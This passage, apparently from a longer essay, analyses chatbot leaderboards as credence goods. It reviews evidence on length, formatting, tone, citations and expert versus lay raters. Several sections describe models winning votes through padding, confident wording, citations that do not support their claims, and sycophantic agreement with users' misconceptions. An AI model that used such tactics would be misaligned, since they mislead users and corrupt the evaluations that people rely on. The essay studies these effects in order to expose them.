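| 50% | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 3.5 |

In the first row, no firm would offer the better model even if developing it were free, because users see an advantage of only 1 and the better model costs 2 more to run. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome a quality trap, in which both firms sell the worse model although everyone together would be better off if one of them sold the better one. In their analysis, one or both firms may instead sell a reliable premium product if development is cheap enough and enough users recognise reliability.

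Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to users' limited understanding. The last row suggests that this is only part of the cause. The trap would shrink considerably if every user recognised reliability, but development costs between 2.2 and 3.5 would still leave both firms with the worse model, because competition prevents the better firm from charging for all of the benefit it creates.

They conclude that competition can reward what users can see before they buy, such as speed and price, over reliability. More competition does not necessarily help, because firms may compete harder on the visible features. Voters may also value speed for more than convenience. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's chatbot arena, warns that they may assume a faster answer is more reliable.

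The preprint contains no data, and some of its assumptions are strong. It assumes that users who cannot recognise reliability give it no value, though real users might infer it from a firm's name or its customers. It also assumes that certification is always truthful, and that there are only two firms and one round of sales, so no firm can build a reputation. The better AI model must be slower and more expensive, which is often but not always true. Firms cannot invest in making answers look good, so the analysis describes neglect of hidden quality better than it describes padding.

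Reputation makes a large difference in another model. In *Agentic AI and hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes consider AI agents that buy answers from other AI models, can pay to verify them, and then resell them to users. A hallucination (a false statement made up by the AI) ends the relationship with the user, so the agents put effort into verification to protect their future income. This works only if users find out about the hallucination. The two models reach different conclusions largely because they make opposite assumptions about whether users find out. An Arena voter who has just read an answer on an unfamiliar subject is closer to the uninformed user in Zhang and colleagues' model.

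A leaderboard could supply the outside comparison of reliability that the market lacks, but only if its voters recognise reliability better than users do. Otherwise, it passes on the voters' judgement of visible traits and makes that judgement look more authoritative.

### Five predictions

If answers are credence goods for many of the people who vote on them, five things should follow.

1. Visible features such as length, formatting and tone should win votes even between answers that are equally accurate. This is the style advantage s, and it should be largest for features that any reader can take in at a glance.

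2. Visible features should matter less as raters become better able to check. In the simple vote model, only their relative importance falls, because the style advantage stays at 0.2 whatever the detection rate. But if voters use style as a guide to accuracy, the style advantage itself should shrink when they can judge accuracy directly.

3. Votes and accuracy should correlate only weakly, at least on questions that voters could not have answered themselves. A comparison of all the models on a leaderboard is a poor test, because a much more capable model probably writes better and knows more. Models of similar general ability, or two answers in the same battle, give a fairer one.

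4. Developers should move effort towards visible features, as the multitask argument of Holmstrom and Milgrom implies. If B's developer halves its error rate from 30% to 15%, the model gains 52 points when voters notice every error but only about 5 when they notice one in ten. A style improvement of 0.03 would also bring 5 points, and it is probably much easier to achieve.

5. Institutions that expose errors should change the order of the models. In the example, raising the detection rate from 0.1 to 1 turns B's lead of 30 points into a lead of 17 for A. If exposing errors left a ranking nearly unchanged, either the votes already reflected accuracy or the models did not differ much in it.

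None of these predictions is decisive alone. Longer answers could win votes for many reasons, and answers could grow longer over time without any developer trying to win votes. The second and fifth predictions are the most informative because they concern what happens when errors become easier to see, and a simple preference for long answers would not explain those effects.

### Rival explanations

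Good presentation may be part of a good answer. Headings help readers find what they need, and a longer reply may cover a case that a shorter one missed. Caoui counts formatting and tone, along with the model's abilities, among the things users value. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of votes from the French arena, cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people on average to remember and apply what they learned. On this view, a ranking that subtracts the effect of style removes real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that voting data alone cannot settle how much of style's effect on votes is bias.

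They propose an experiment that would keep an answer's content fixed and vary its formatting at random. If the plain version won as often as the formatted one, formatting would have been getting credit for the content that usually comes with it. If the formatted version won more often, the formatting itself would be winning votes, but that would not show whether it had helped readers or merely impressed them. To find out, the researchers would also have to test the readers afterwards, for example by asking how long the rice keeps and what they would do with a nine-day-old portion.

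Comparing lay and expert raters would also help. Someone who likes headings because they save time should like them just as much on a subject she knows, while someone who takes them as a sign of competence should need them less there. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest a related test. If formatting works as a cue, it should matter most when voters have seen only one reply from each model, and less once they have watched the models handle follow-up questions and corrections.

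Voters may also be able to check the facts but not bother, since checking is slow and earns them nothing. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues did look for sources to verify details when they had a question to answer correctly. In the vote model, laziness and ignorance both appear as a low detection rate, so the ranking is the same, but the remedies differ. Paying for correct votes or putting a link beside each claim should raise the detection rate sharply if voters are lazy. If they lack the knowledge to judge even the sources, payment will do little and a leaderboard needs expert raters.

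The mix of prompts could also produce a weak correlation between votes and accuracy, even if voters judged every fact correctly. Suppose that in 60 battles out of 100 the voter wants a poem, a plan or a friendly email, and B wins 39 of these because it writes better. In the other 40 the voter wants a fact, and B wins only 16 because voters catch its errors. B wins 55 battles in all and ranks above A. Caoui found that what people want from an answer varies a good deal from prompt to prompt, so this is a real possibility.

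Separating the battles by type of prompt would test whether the mix of prompts is the whole explanation. If it is, accuracy should decide battles over factual questions, even when the voter doesn't know the subject. If voters cannot judge the facts, visible features should still decide those battles, and accuracy should count mainly where the voter already knew the answer. A good test therefore needs a record of what the voter knew as well as what she asked.

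## Which visible features win votes

Arena keeps the answers its voters compared but doesn't record what they knew before they asked. The first prediction, that visible features win votes, is therefore by far the easiest of the five to examine. LMSYS, Scale AI and the team behind Arena's search leaderboard all found that longer answers win more often. The reason is harder to establish, because a longer answer may be padded or may contain more of what the voter wanted.

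### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) traced part of the puzzle to presentation and introduced a correction, style control. It measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The Bradley-Terry formula then gains four terms:

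log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here a and b are the two models' scores, as before. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a style coefficient, the weight of that feature in predicting votes. The fit estimates the scores and the style coefficients together. Arena says it uses Bradley-Terry partly because such terms are easy to add.

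The difference in length is relative:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The formula divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more when the answers are short. It gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS treats the other three features the same way and then rescales all four, which makes their coefficients comparable.

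Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of battles between equally strong models. That extra length is worth 43 Arena points, while one standard deviation more of lists is worth about 5. The style advantage of 0.2 in the previous section's vote model was invented, but its size is realistic.

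The formatting coefficients look so small partly because long answers also tend to have more lists, and the fit attributes most of the shared effect to length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

The fit can separate the effect of length from that of ability because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long, after adjusting for the strength of its opponents, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The estimated effect of length therefore can't be explained simply by stronger models writing longer answers.

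Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, a lead of 0.405 in log-odds or 70 points, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. Style control attributes 0.249 of the lead to length. The remaining 0.156 is worth 27 points, so A still ranks above B. But any model that writes at B's length and was between 27 and 70 points ahead of B moves from below A to above it.

### The rankings of August 2024

The correction changed the order a good deal. The table gives the ranks of six models on the overall leaderboard under each version of the correction.

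| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The four models in the table and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had shared sixth place. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth, while the leader stayed first. Small changes in score could cause such large moves because the models' scores were close together.

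On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth. LMSYS also wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its rank only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts and did not change overall.

Claude 3 Opus is the clearest case of a model losing votes because of plain formatting. Correcting for length alone raised it two places, while correcting for formatting alone raised it eight. Formatting can therefore matter a lot for a particular model even though its average effect is small.

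### Tone

By the spring of 2025, new models on the site had become noticeably more cheerful. Chen, Chiang and colleagues therefore added tone and emojis to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Style coefficient |
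|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length again had by far the largest coefficient. Voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones, but the gap between very positive and neutral answers was about 0.054, less than a quarter of the length coefficient. Emojis made almost no difference after controlling for tone and the other features, which is surprising given how often critics of the leaderboard mention them.

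In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The regression shows a much smaller effect, probably because positive answers also tend to be longer and to come from models that win for other reasons. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it declines. In those conversations the harsh tone is what the user asked for, so a regression that treats tone as purely stylistic will give misleading results.

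More worryingly, neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The instructions to Gemini defined neutral as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective", which is how many people would want a chatbot to sound when they ask how long rice keeps. Chen and colleagues thought voters might find neutral answers disengaged, especially in creative tasks, but they did not publish separate figures for factual questions.

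### Where Arena uses the correction now

The style-controlled ranking began as an option and is now the default for text. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, labels Arena's text scores of 28 October 2026 as the style-controlled default view. The ranking code that LMArena released in December 2025 includes the style-control terms.

In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting for style on its search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web before answering, and returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It made the change because style affects votes differently in search than in chat, and said it would study the difference.

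Length and formatting still help models win battles, but the text leaderboard's default score subtracts their estimated effect. The complaint that a model can reach the top just by writing more is therefore out of date. A critic now has to show either that the estimate is wrong or that some visible feature the score doesn't correct for is winning votes.

### Scale's leaderboard

Arena's visitors might be unusual, but a second leaderboard found similar tastes in a different setting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers during an ordinary conversation. One comes from the model they were already using and the other from a rival, and the application hides which is which. About 60% of these users took part in three battles or fewer, and 88.6% have a college degree.

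The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The figures don't add up to 100% partly because users can also declare a tie.) These are raw rates, and a gap of 2,000 tokens is very large, so they are not comparable with LMSYS's coefficient. But they do suggest that university-educated people also like long answers.

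Scale's users also preferred answers that took longer to load. The worry in *compar:IA* was the opposite, that people would take speed as a sign of reliability. Scale suggests that users may subconsciously read a delay as a sign of deeper thought. If so, loading time is an unusually pure cue, because a delay adds nothing to the text. Scale adds that some unmeasured difference between the models could also explain the pattern.

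With all of Scale's corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Correcting for length alone was enough to move Gemini 2.5 Pro to fourth. Some of these effects can be accidental. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text because of how its API worked, and it moved from ninth to fifth when Scale corrected for formatting alone.

The correction for loading time also shows how style control can go too far. Some models come in a "thinking" version, which reasons for longer before it answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from a tie for second place in the uncorrected ranking to seventh when Scale corrected only for loading time. But the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, presumably because the extra reasoning improved the answers. If so, correcting for the delay removes some real quality from the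 score along with the bias.

### Citations

Length, headers and cheerfulness are at most loose signs of accuracy. Citations are a more direct sign, because each one presents a specific page as support for a claim, but they are also easy for a model to add.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models that search the web, collected on Arena's site between March and May 2025. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209 in the same kind of regression as style control.

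Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether it mattered what the citations pointed to. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and used an AI model to split each answer into claims and judge whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then put the number of claims in each category into the regression.

| Citations in the answer | Style coefficient |
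|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | 0.29 |
| The page is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| The page contradicts the claim | Not statistically significant |

Citations that did not support the claim increased voters' preference for an answer almost as much as citations that did. This is the best evidence so far that voters reward overcharging, which here means claiming support that isn't there, as a mechanic might bill for a part he never fitted.

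I would not conclude much from the last row. Voters who opened contradictory sources should be less likely to vote for the answer. The regression shows no clear sign of this, but contradictions may have been too rare in 800 conversations for an effect to be detectable.

The evidence in the first two rows is stronger but also has weaknesses. Answers with more cited claims are usually longer and fuller, so both coefficients may partly reflect length or coverage. The irrelevant citations were also often near misses, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, which a voter would catch only by reading closely. But neither point explains why actual support added so little to a citation's effect on votes.

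The kind of source also mattered. Answers that cited social media, community blogs or technical sites such as Stack Overflow did better, while answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.071. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and concluded that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old when it is about current events. Voters therefore seem to have been using judgement here more than being gullible.

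Voters favored length less on simple factual questions, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. The coefficient for length was 0.156 on these questions, compared with 0.334 over all the search battles. Someone who wants a date has little use for a long answer. The difference weakens the idea that voters always treat length as a sign of knowledge, although longer answers were still more likely to win on these questions.

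### Confident wording and agreement with the user

A confident tone is even easier to produce than a citation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers marked in the answers with the errors that the researchers found. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers.

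In the vote model, this means confidence lowers the detection rate d, so it helps an inaccurate model more than an accurate one, because the inaccurate model makes more errors that voters can miss. Voters' preference for headings does not have this effect, since it gives the same advantage to any model that uses them.

Admitting doubt can lower readers' trust even when it helps them answer correctly. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but got more of the questions right. The experiment had no vote, so it doesn't show whether participants would have voted for the hedged answers, though their lower trust suggests they might not have.

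The main study of agreement with the user is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues. They analysed human choices between pairs of answers in a dataset Anthropic had used for training. Among the many features they compared, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

That analysis is observational, but they also ran a more direct test. They wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception, and asked people to choose between a truthful correction and a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. People usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The theory of credence goods would predict this, since it expects flattery to do best where the reader can't check the answer.

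The raters in this test were judging an answer to someone else's mistake. As Shapira and colleagues conjecture, the preference for answers that agree with the user may well be stronger on Arena, where people rate answers to their own prompts.

### Padding or substance

The regressions all show that longer answers tend to win, but not that making an answer longer would help it win. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Comparing a model with itself does not remove the problem, because a model's unusually long answers may also have more substance.

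Only an experiment that varies length while keeping substance fixed can separate their effects. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the study of tone eight months later was still observational. Miroyan and colleagues also leave causal tests to future work. Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment that fixes content and randomises formatting, which would fill much of this gap.

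*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence on length. Participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. It is still unknown how much of the 0.249 on Arena comes from this effect and how much from fuller answers.

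Miroyan and colleagues also ran the opposite test, improving the substance and removing one of the cues. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and switched off citations so that voters could not see which version had searched. In 544 battles, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. On simple factual questions, however, voters clearly preferred the version that had searched.

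This suggests that voters can tell when an answer rests on better information even without a citation, which is encouraging for the leaderboard. But the searching version's answers also contained more exact figures, dates and names, and voters may have been responding to the exactness itself. A model could win some of the same votes with made-up figures. On prompts that asked the model to rework a text, voters slightly preferred the version without search, and Miroyan and colleagues thought its lists and headings might be the reason.

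Arena argues that voters are right to reward style, because a chatbot has to communicate well, but it worries more that a stylish answer may conceal errors. I think both points are correct, and together they weaken the case for style control. Subtracting the effect of headings removes a real merit if they help readers, and does not reveal any errors they conceal. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) accepts that style control does not reveal errors, and describes Arena's newer ranking, which includes checked claims, as a way to measure the problem directly.

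### Surge AI's audit

Staff at Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, analysed 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company blames voters who skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the longer, better formatted or more confident one.

In one of its two examples, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer had it right. In the other, the winner said that a round nine-inch cake pan is the same size as a nine-by-thirteen-inch rectangular pan. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan's is 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan would overflow the round one. A voter could have checked this in a minute with a calculator, so the error went unnoticed more from lack of effort than lack of knowledge.

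The 52% figure is much harder to interpret. With two options, a coin toss would disagree with Surge about half the time, so taken literally, the result means that Arena's votes are worthless as a guide to quality. Agreement was higher in other comparisons. The Berkeley students who re-judged battles for Chiang and colleagues usually agreed with the crowd, and experts agreed with Search Arena users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

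The article gives the total and the two examples, but it does not explain how Surge chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won or how they treated ties. Selecting battles that already looked suspicious would produce a high figure, and so would counting "tie" votes as mistakes. A judge can also disagree with a vote that was not a mistake, since sensible people can prefer different poems. Surge also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because developers who lose faith in unpaid voters may buy its evaluations instead.

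The examples show that false answers can beat true ones, but without the missing details, the percentage is very weak evidence of how often this happens. Surge's claim about emojis also fits poorly with the regression by Chen and colleagues, in which emojis had almost no effect.

### Style control as an equal mark-up

In the garage model, a mechanic who earns the same mark-up on every repair has no incentive to lie about which one is needed. An uncorrected leaderboard rewards long answers more than short ones, and style control is meant to remove that difference. A developer can still win more battles by lengthening its model's answers, but the regression adjusts the model's score for the effect of length. If the style coefficient equals the true effect of padding, the longer answers don't raise the score.

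Style control partly answers the earlier objection that a developer cannot change its price list, because the leaderboard's organiser can change it for every developer. But full style control discards a cue that still contains some information, so in Frankel and Kartik's analysis an organiser should only reduce the cue's weight.

The mark-ups are equal only if the coefficient is right, and it probably isn't. Suppose that padding every answer by one unit raises the log-odds of winning by 0.15, and that the rest of the 0.249 reflects the useful content that long answers usually contain. The correction subtracts the full 0.249, so padding lowers a developer's corrected log-odds by 0.099, or about 17 points. This discourages padding, but the correction treats all length alike. Suppose another developer adds a unit of important safety warnings to every answer, and voters value them so little that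 they raise the log-odds by only 0.1. That developer loses about 26 points. The incentive is the same as for the garage that charges 5 and 7, which earns more on the cheap repair and leaves customers with less than they need.

A single coefficient also cannot suit every question. On Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall and 0.156 on factual questions. Subtracting 0.334 everywhere would overcorrect a model's score on factual questions by about 31 points for each extra unit of length. The correction adjusts only for features in the regression. LMSYS's original four features did not include tone, citations or confident wording, so a developer could still gain votes through any of them.

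An equal mark-up on every repair is enough to keep a mechanic honest because the mechanic already knows the fault. A developer with no incentive to pad answers still has to work to make its model accurate, and style control provides no incentive for that work.

Style control cannot detect errors either, because no term in the formula depends on whether an answer is true. If two answers about the rice have the same length and layout, but one gives four days and the other ten, every z is zero and the fit treats the battle as it would without style control.

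In the vote model, perfect style control would remove B's style advantage of 0.2 and leave only the effect of the errors that voters notice. If they notice one error in ten, A now correctly ranks above B, but by only 5 points, compared with 52 if they noticed every error. If B's fluent style hides so many of its errors that voters notice as many in A as in B, the two tie, although B is wrong twice as often.

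## Do expert raters vote differently

The second prediction is that visible features such as length matter less to voters who can judge the content. A clean test would show the same pairs of answers to two groups that differ only in knowledge and compare their style coefficients. The evidence only approximates this test, because the groups usually also differ in the questions they ask, the time they take or the answers they see.

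### Arena's expert ranking

In November 2025, Arena added Arena Expert, a leaderboard for the most advanced prompts. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the scores of 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost equal scores on general prompts but very different scores on expert ones.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts | Change |
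|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

These scores give Opus a 49% chance of beating Grok on a general prompt and a 65% chance on an expert one. Versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

The second column of scores comes from votes on prompts that look expert-written, but the voters may not be experts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, which introduced the ranking, explains that an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, selects the prompts based only on whether their reasoning and framing look like an expert's. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. The method doesn't check the voter's job or training, and LMArena expects the labels to be noisier than those of hired experts. However, LMArena describes the ranking as including "only the hardest prompts from expert users",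 and a help page from Arena, updated in March 2026, attributes the prompts to "expert contributors".

In one prompt with the expert label, a user asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A student who didn't understand the theorem could easily have written this, and would struggle to judge the reply. Another prompt comes from a user who first thought that all organisms have exactly three kinds of ribosomal RNA, and then accepted that eukaryotes have four. This voter seems to know far more biology than most people but still got a basic fact wrong.

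Harder prompts could also produce the gap between Opus and Grok without any change in the voters. Suppose two models give equally attractive answers, and voters notice half of all errors on every kind of prompt. If model A is wrong on 5% of general prompts and model B on 10%, A leads by 9 points in the vote model. If A is wrong on 20% of expert prompts and B on 60%, A leads by 69 points, because the difference in their error rates is larger.

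Some of LMArena's own figures fit the explanation that expert prompts separate models more because they are harder, whoever votes. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on "hard" prompts and 84 on expert ones. About a third of all prompts are labeled hard, so the wider spread on those prompts doesn't come from a small group of expert voters. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while other models typically lost 9. Extra reasoning should help most on difficult problems, regardless of who votes. Opus 4.5 is an exception, gaining 85 points without extended reasoning and only 52 with it.

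The expert ranking fares better when compared with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that uses the judgements of hired professionals. Five models appear in both, in the same order except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro change places. Those two were four points apart on Arena Expert, well within the margin of error. The expert ranking therefore probably reflects something that professionals also see, although five models are very few and the tasks are difficult in both.

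None of this directly tests the prediction, which concerns the style coefficients. LMArena's comparison does not give them for expert prompts.

### Researchers as voters

Many of the voters on SciArena, a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, are researchers whose backgrounds are known. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment of 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had written at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. When a researcher asks a question, the site retrieves 30 relevant passages from papers and gives the same passages to two models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes.

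Zhao and colleagues had 20,832 votes by January 2026. They fitted the same kind of regression that style control uses and compared their coefficients with those from three leaderboards open to the public, including Vision Arena, where users ask about images.

| Leaderboard | Voters | Length | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 0.25 | Not given |
| Vision Arena | Public | 0.27 | Not given |
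| Search Arena | Public | 0.33 | 0.209 |
| SciArena | Mostly researchers | 0.141 | 0.039 |

If one unit is a standard deviation in each case, an extra unit of length is worth about 57 points on Search Arena and 24 on SciArena. An extra unit of citations is worth 36 points on Search Arena and 7 on SciArena.

The researchers also favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavored those with citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the answer (−0.154). On Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, so citing sources that don't support the answer seems to win votes from the public but lose them among researchers.

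Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena's expert voters are less biased by length. However, SciArena also differs from the other sites in ways unrelated to expertise. It tells models to write plain text and uses another model to make the formatting consistent, so the answers look more alike. If the answers also vary less in length, one standard deviation is a smaller difference in length, and the length coefficient would shrink even if the voters had the same tastes as the public.

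The researchers' votes were consistent. On a sample of 400 questions, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers judged the same answers again after two weeks or more, they repeated their votes 94% of the time. This rules out careless clicking, but a stable bias would produce the same figures.

Another check showed that even people who build tools for scientists have narrow expertise. Three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They could not judge 17 of them, about one in nine, because they did not know the subject. They considered 12 of the other 133 to be wrong.

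### The citation study of August 2026

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 of SciArena's votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a separate set of scholarly questions with answers judged by a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. Raters in both datasets could consult the cited sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation and the other features were held fixed.

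| Feature | SciArena raters | ResearchQA raters |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the rival answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or the reverse. Raters rightly penalised these heavily, because a reference that readers can't trace may be invented.

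The negative figures for the number of citations seem to contradict SciArena's small positive coefficient, although both come from largely the same votes. They differ because Hou and colleagues' regression holds the diversity of sources fixed. It measures diversity by entropy, which depends on how evenly an answer spreads its citations among its sources. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that cites each of them twice has eight citations but the same entropy. At a given level of diversity, more citations therefore mostly mean more repetition, which the raters disliked.

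Length changes similarly, and no longer has a reliable effect on SciArena once the regression accounts for content that only one answer has. This result suggests that the coefficient of 0.141 mainly reflected researchers' preference for fuller answers, and it is the best evidence on length in favour of the prediction.

ResearchQA suggests the opposite. Greater length is associated with a gain of 21.4 points, which would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 71%, and the raters have more education than almost anyone on Arena. But every pair in this dataset compares GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't adjust for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote answers that were both longer and better, the regression would attribute the effect of quality to length. The SciArena analysis avoids this problem because it covers 23 models and adjusts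 for each. All these estimates are correlations, and Hou and colleagues don't resolve the conflict over length.

Four AI models also judged the same pairs, without access to the sources. Three of the four favoured longer answers on both datasets, by between 6 and 11 points. The exception was Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers. None of the four penalised mismatched citations as strongly as the human raters did.

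When the researchers tampered with the reference lists, shuffling the words in titles or changing the years made the AI judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping web addresses between references lowered their preference by only 2 to 4 points, although a reader who clicked on one would land on the wrong paper. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for experts in checking references, at least when they cannot open the sources. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the best AI judge agreed with researchers' votes 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

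### The same answers, rated by lay people and professionals

Other studies compare expert and lay raters more cleanly because both groups read the same texts. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Three specialists and three patients compared doctors' answers with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), without knowing which was which. Together, the six raters chose ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 comparisons.

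Patients and specialists both rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete than the doctors', but the specialists rated the doctors' answers as more accurate. The combined accuracy scores were almost equal, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors, so the patients leaned towards ChatGPT on accuracy. Credence goods theory would predict this split, since anyone comparing two answers can notice that one leaves something out, but only someone who knows the disease can tell that a dosage is wrong.

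The split on accuracy is weak evidence, though. The p-value for the specialists was 0.02, but the study made many comparisons, and Yan and colleagues discounted a similar result for empathy for that reason. Each group also had only three people, which is too few to separate the effect of training from personal differences.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience read 70 pairs of answers from physicians and ChatGPT.

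| Evaluator | Preferred the physician | Reported an error in ChatGPT's answer | Reported an error in the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The evaluators disagreed a lot about errors but very little about which answer was better. When one answer is much worse, an evaluator may not need to notice every mistake to vote against it. The error figures don't measure how many real errors each evaluator caught, because an evaluator can also mistake a true statement for an error. Experience had no consistent effect on the number of errors reported, since the beginner reported more in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did.

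Lay people are sometimes wary of AI medical advice, but they don't judge it reliably. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, however, a panel of patients gave a chatbot's advice on medical decisions one of the two lowest ratings for trustworthiness 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' advice. They saw no significant difference on general patient education. The panel also found the chatbot's advice on decisions less complete, which may have made them suspicious.

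The gap between lay people and professionals is far larger in creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI models worked only from prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred passages by human writers, with odds between 6:1 and 8:1, while the general readers preferred the AI's writing. The trained readers also agreed with one another moderately well about quality (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

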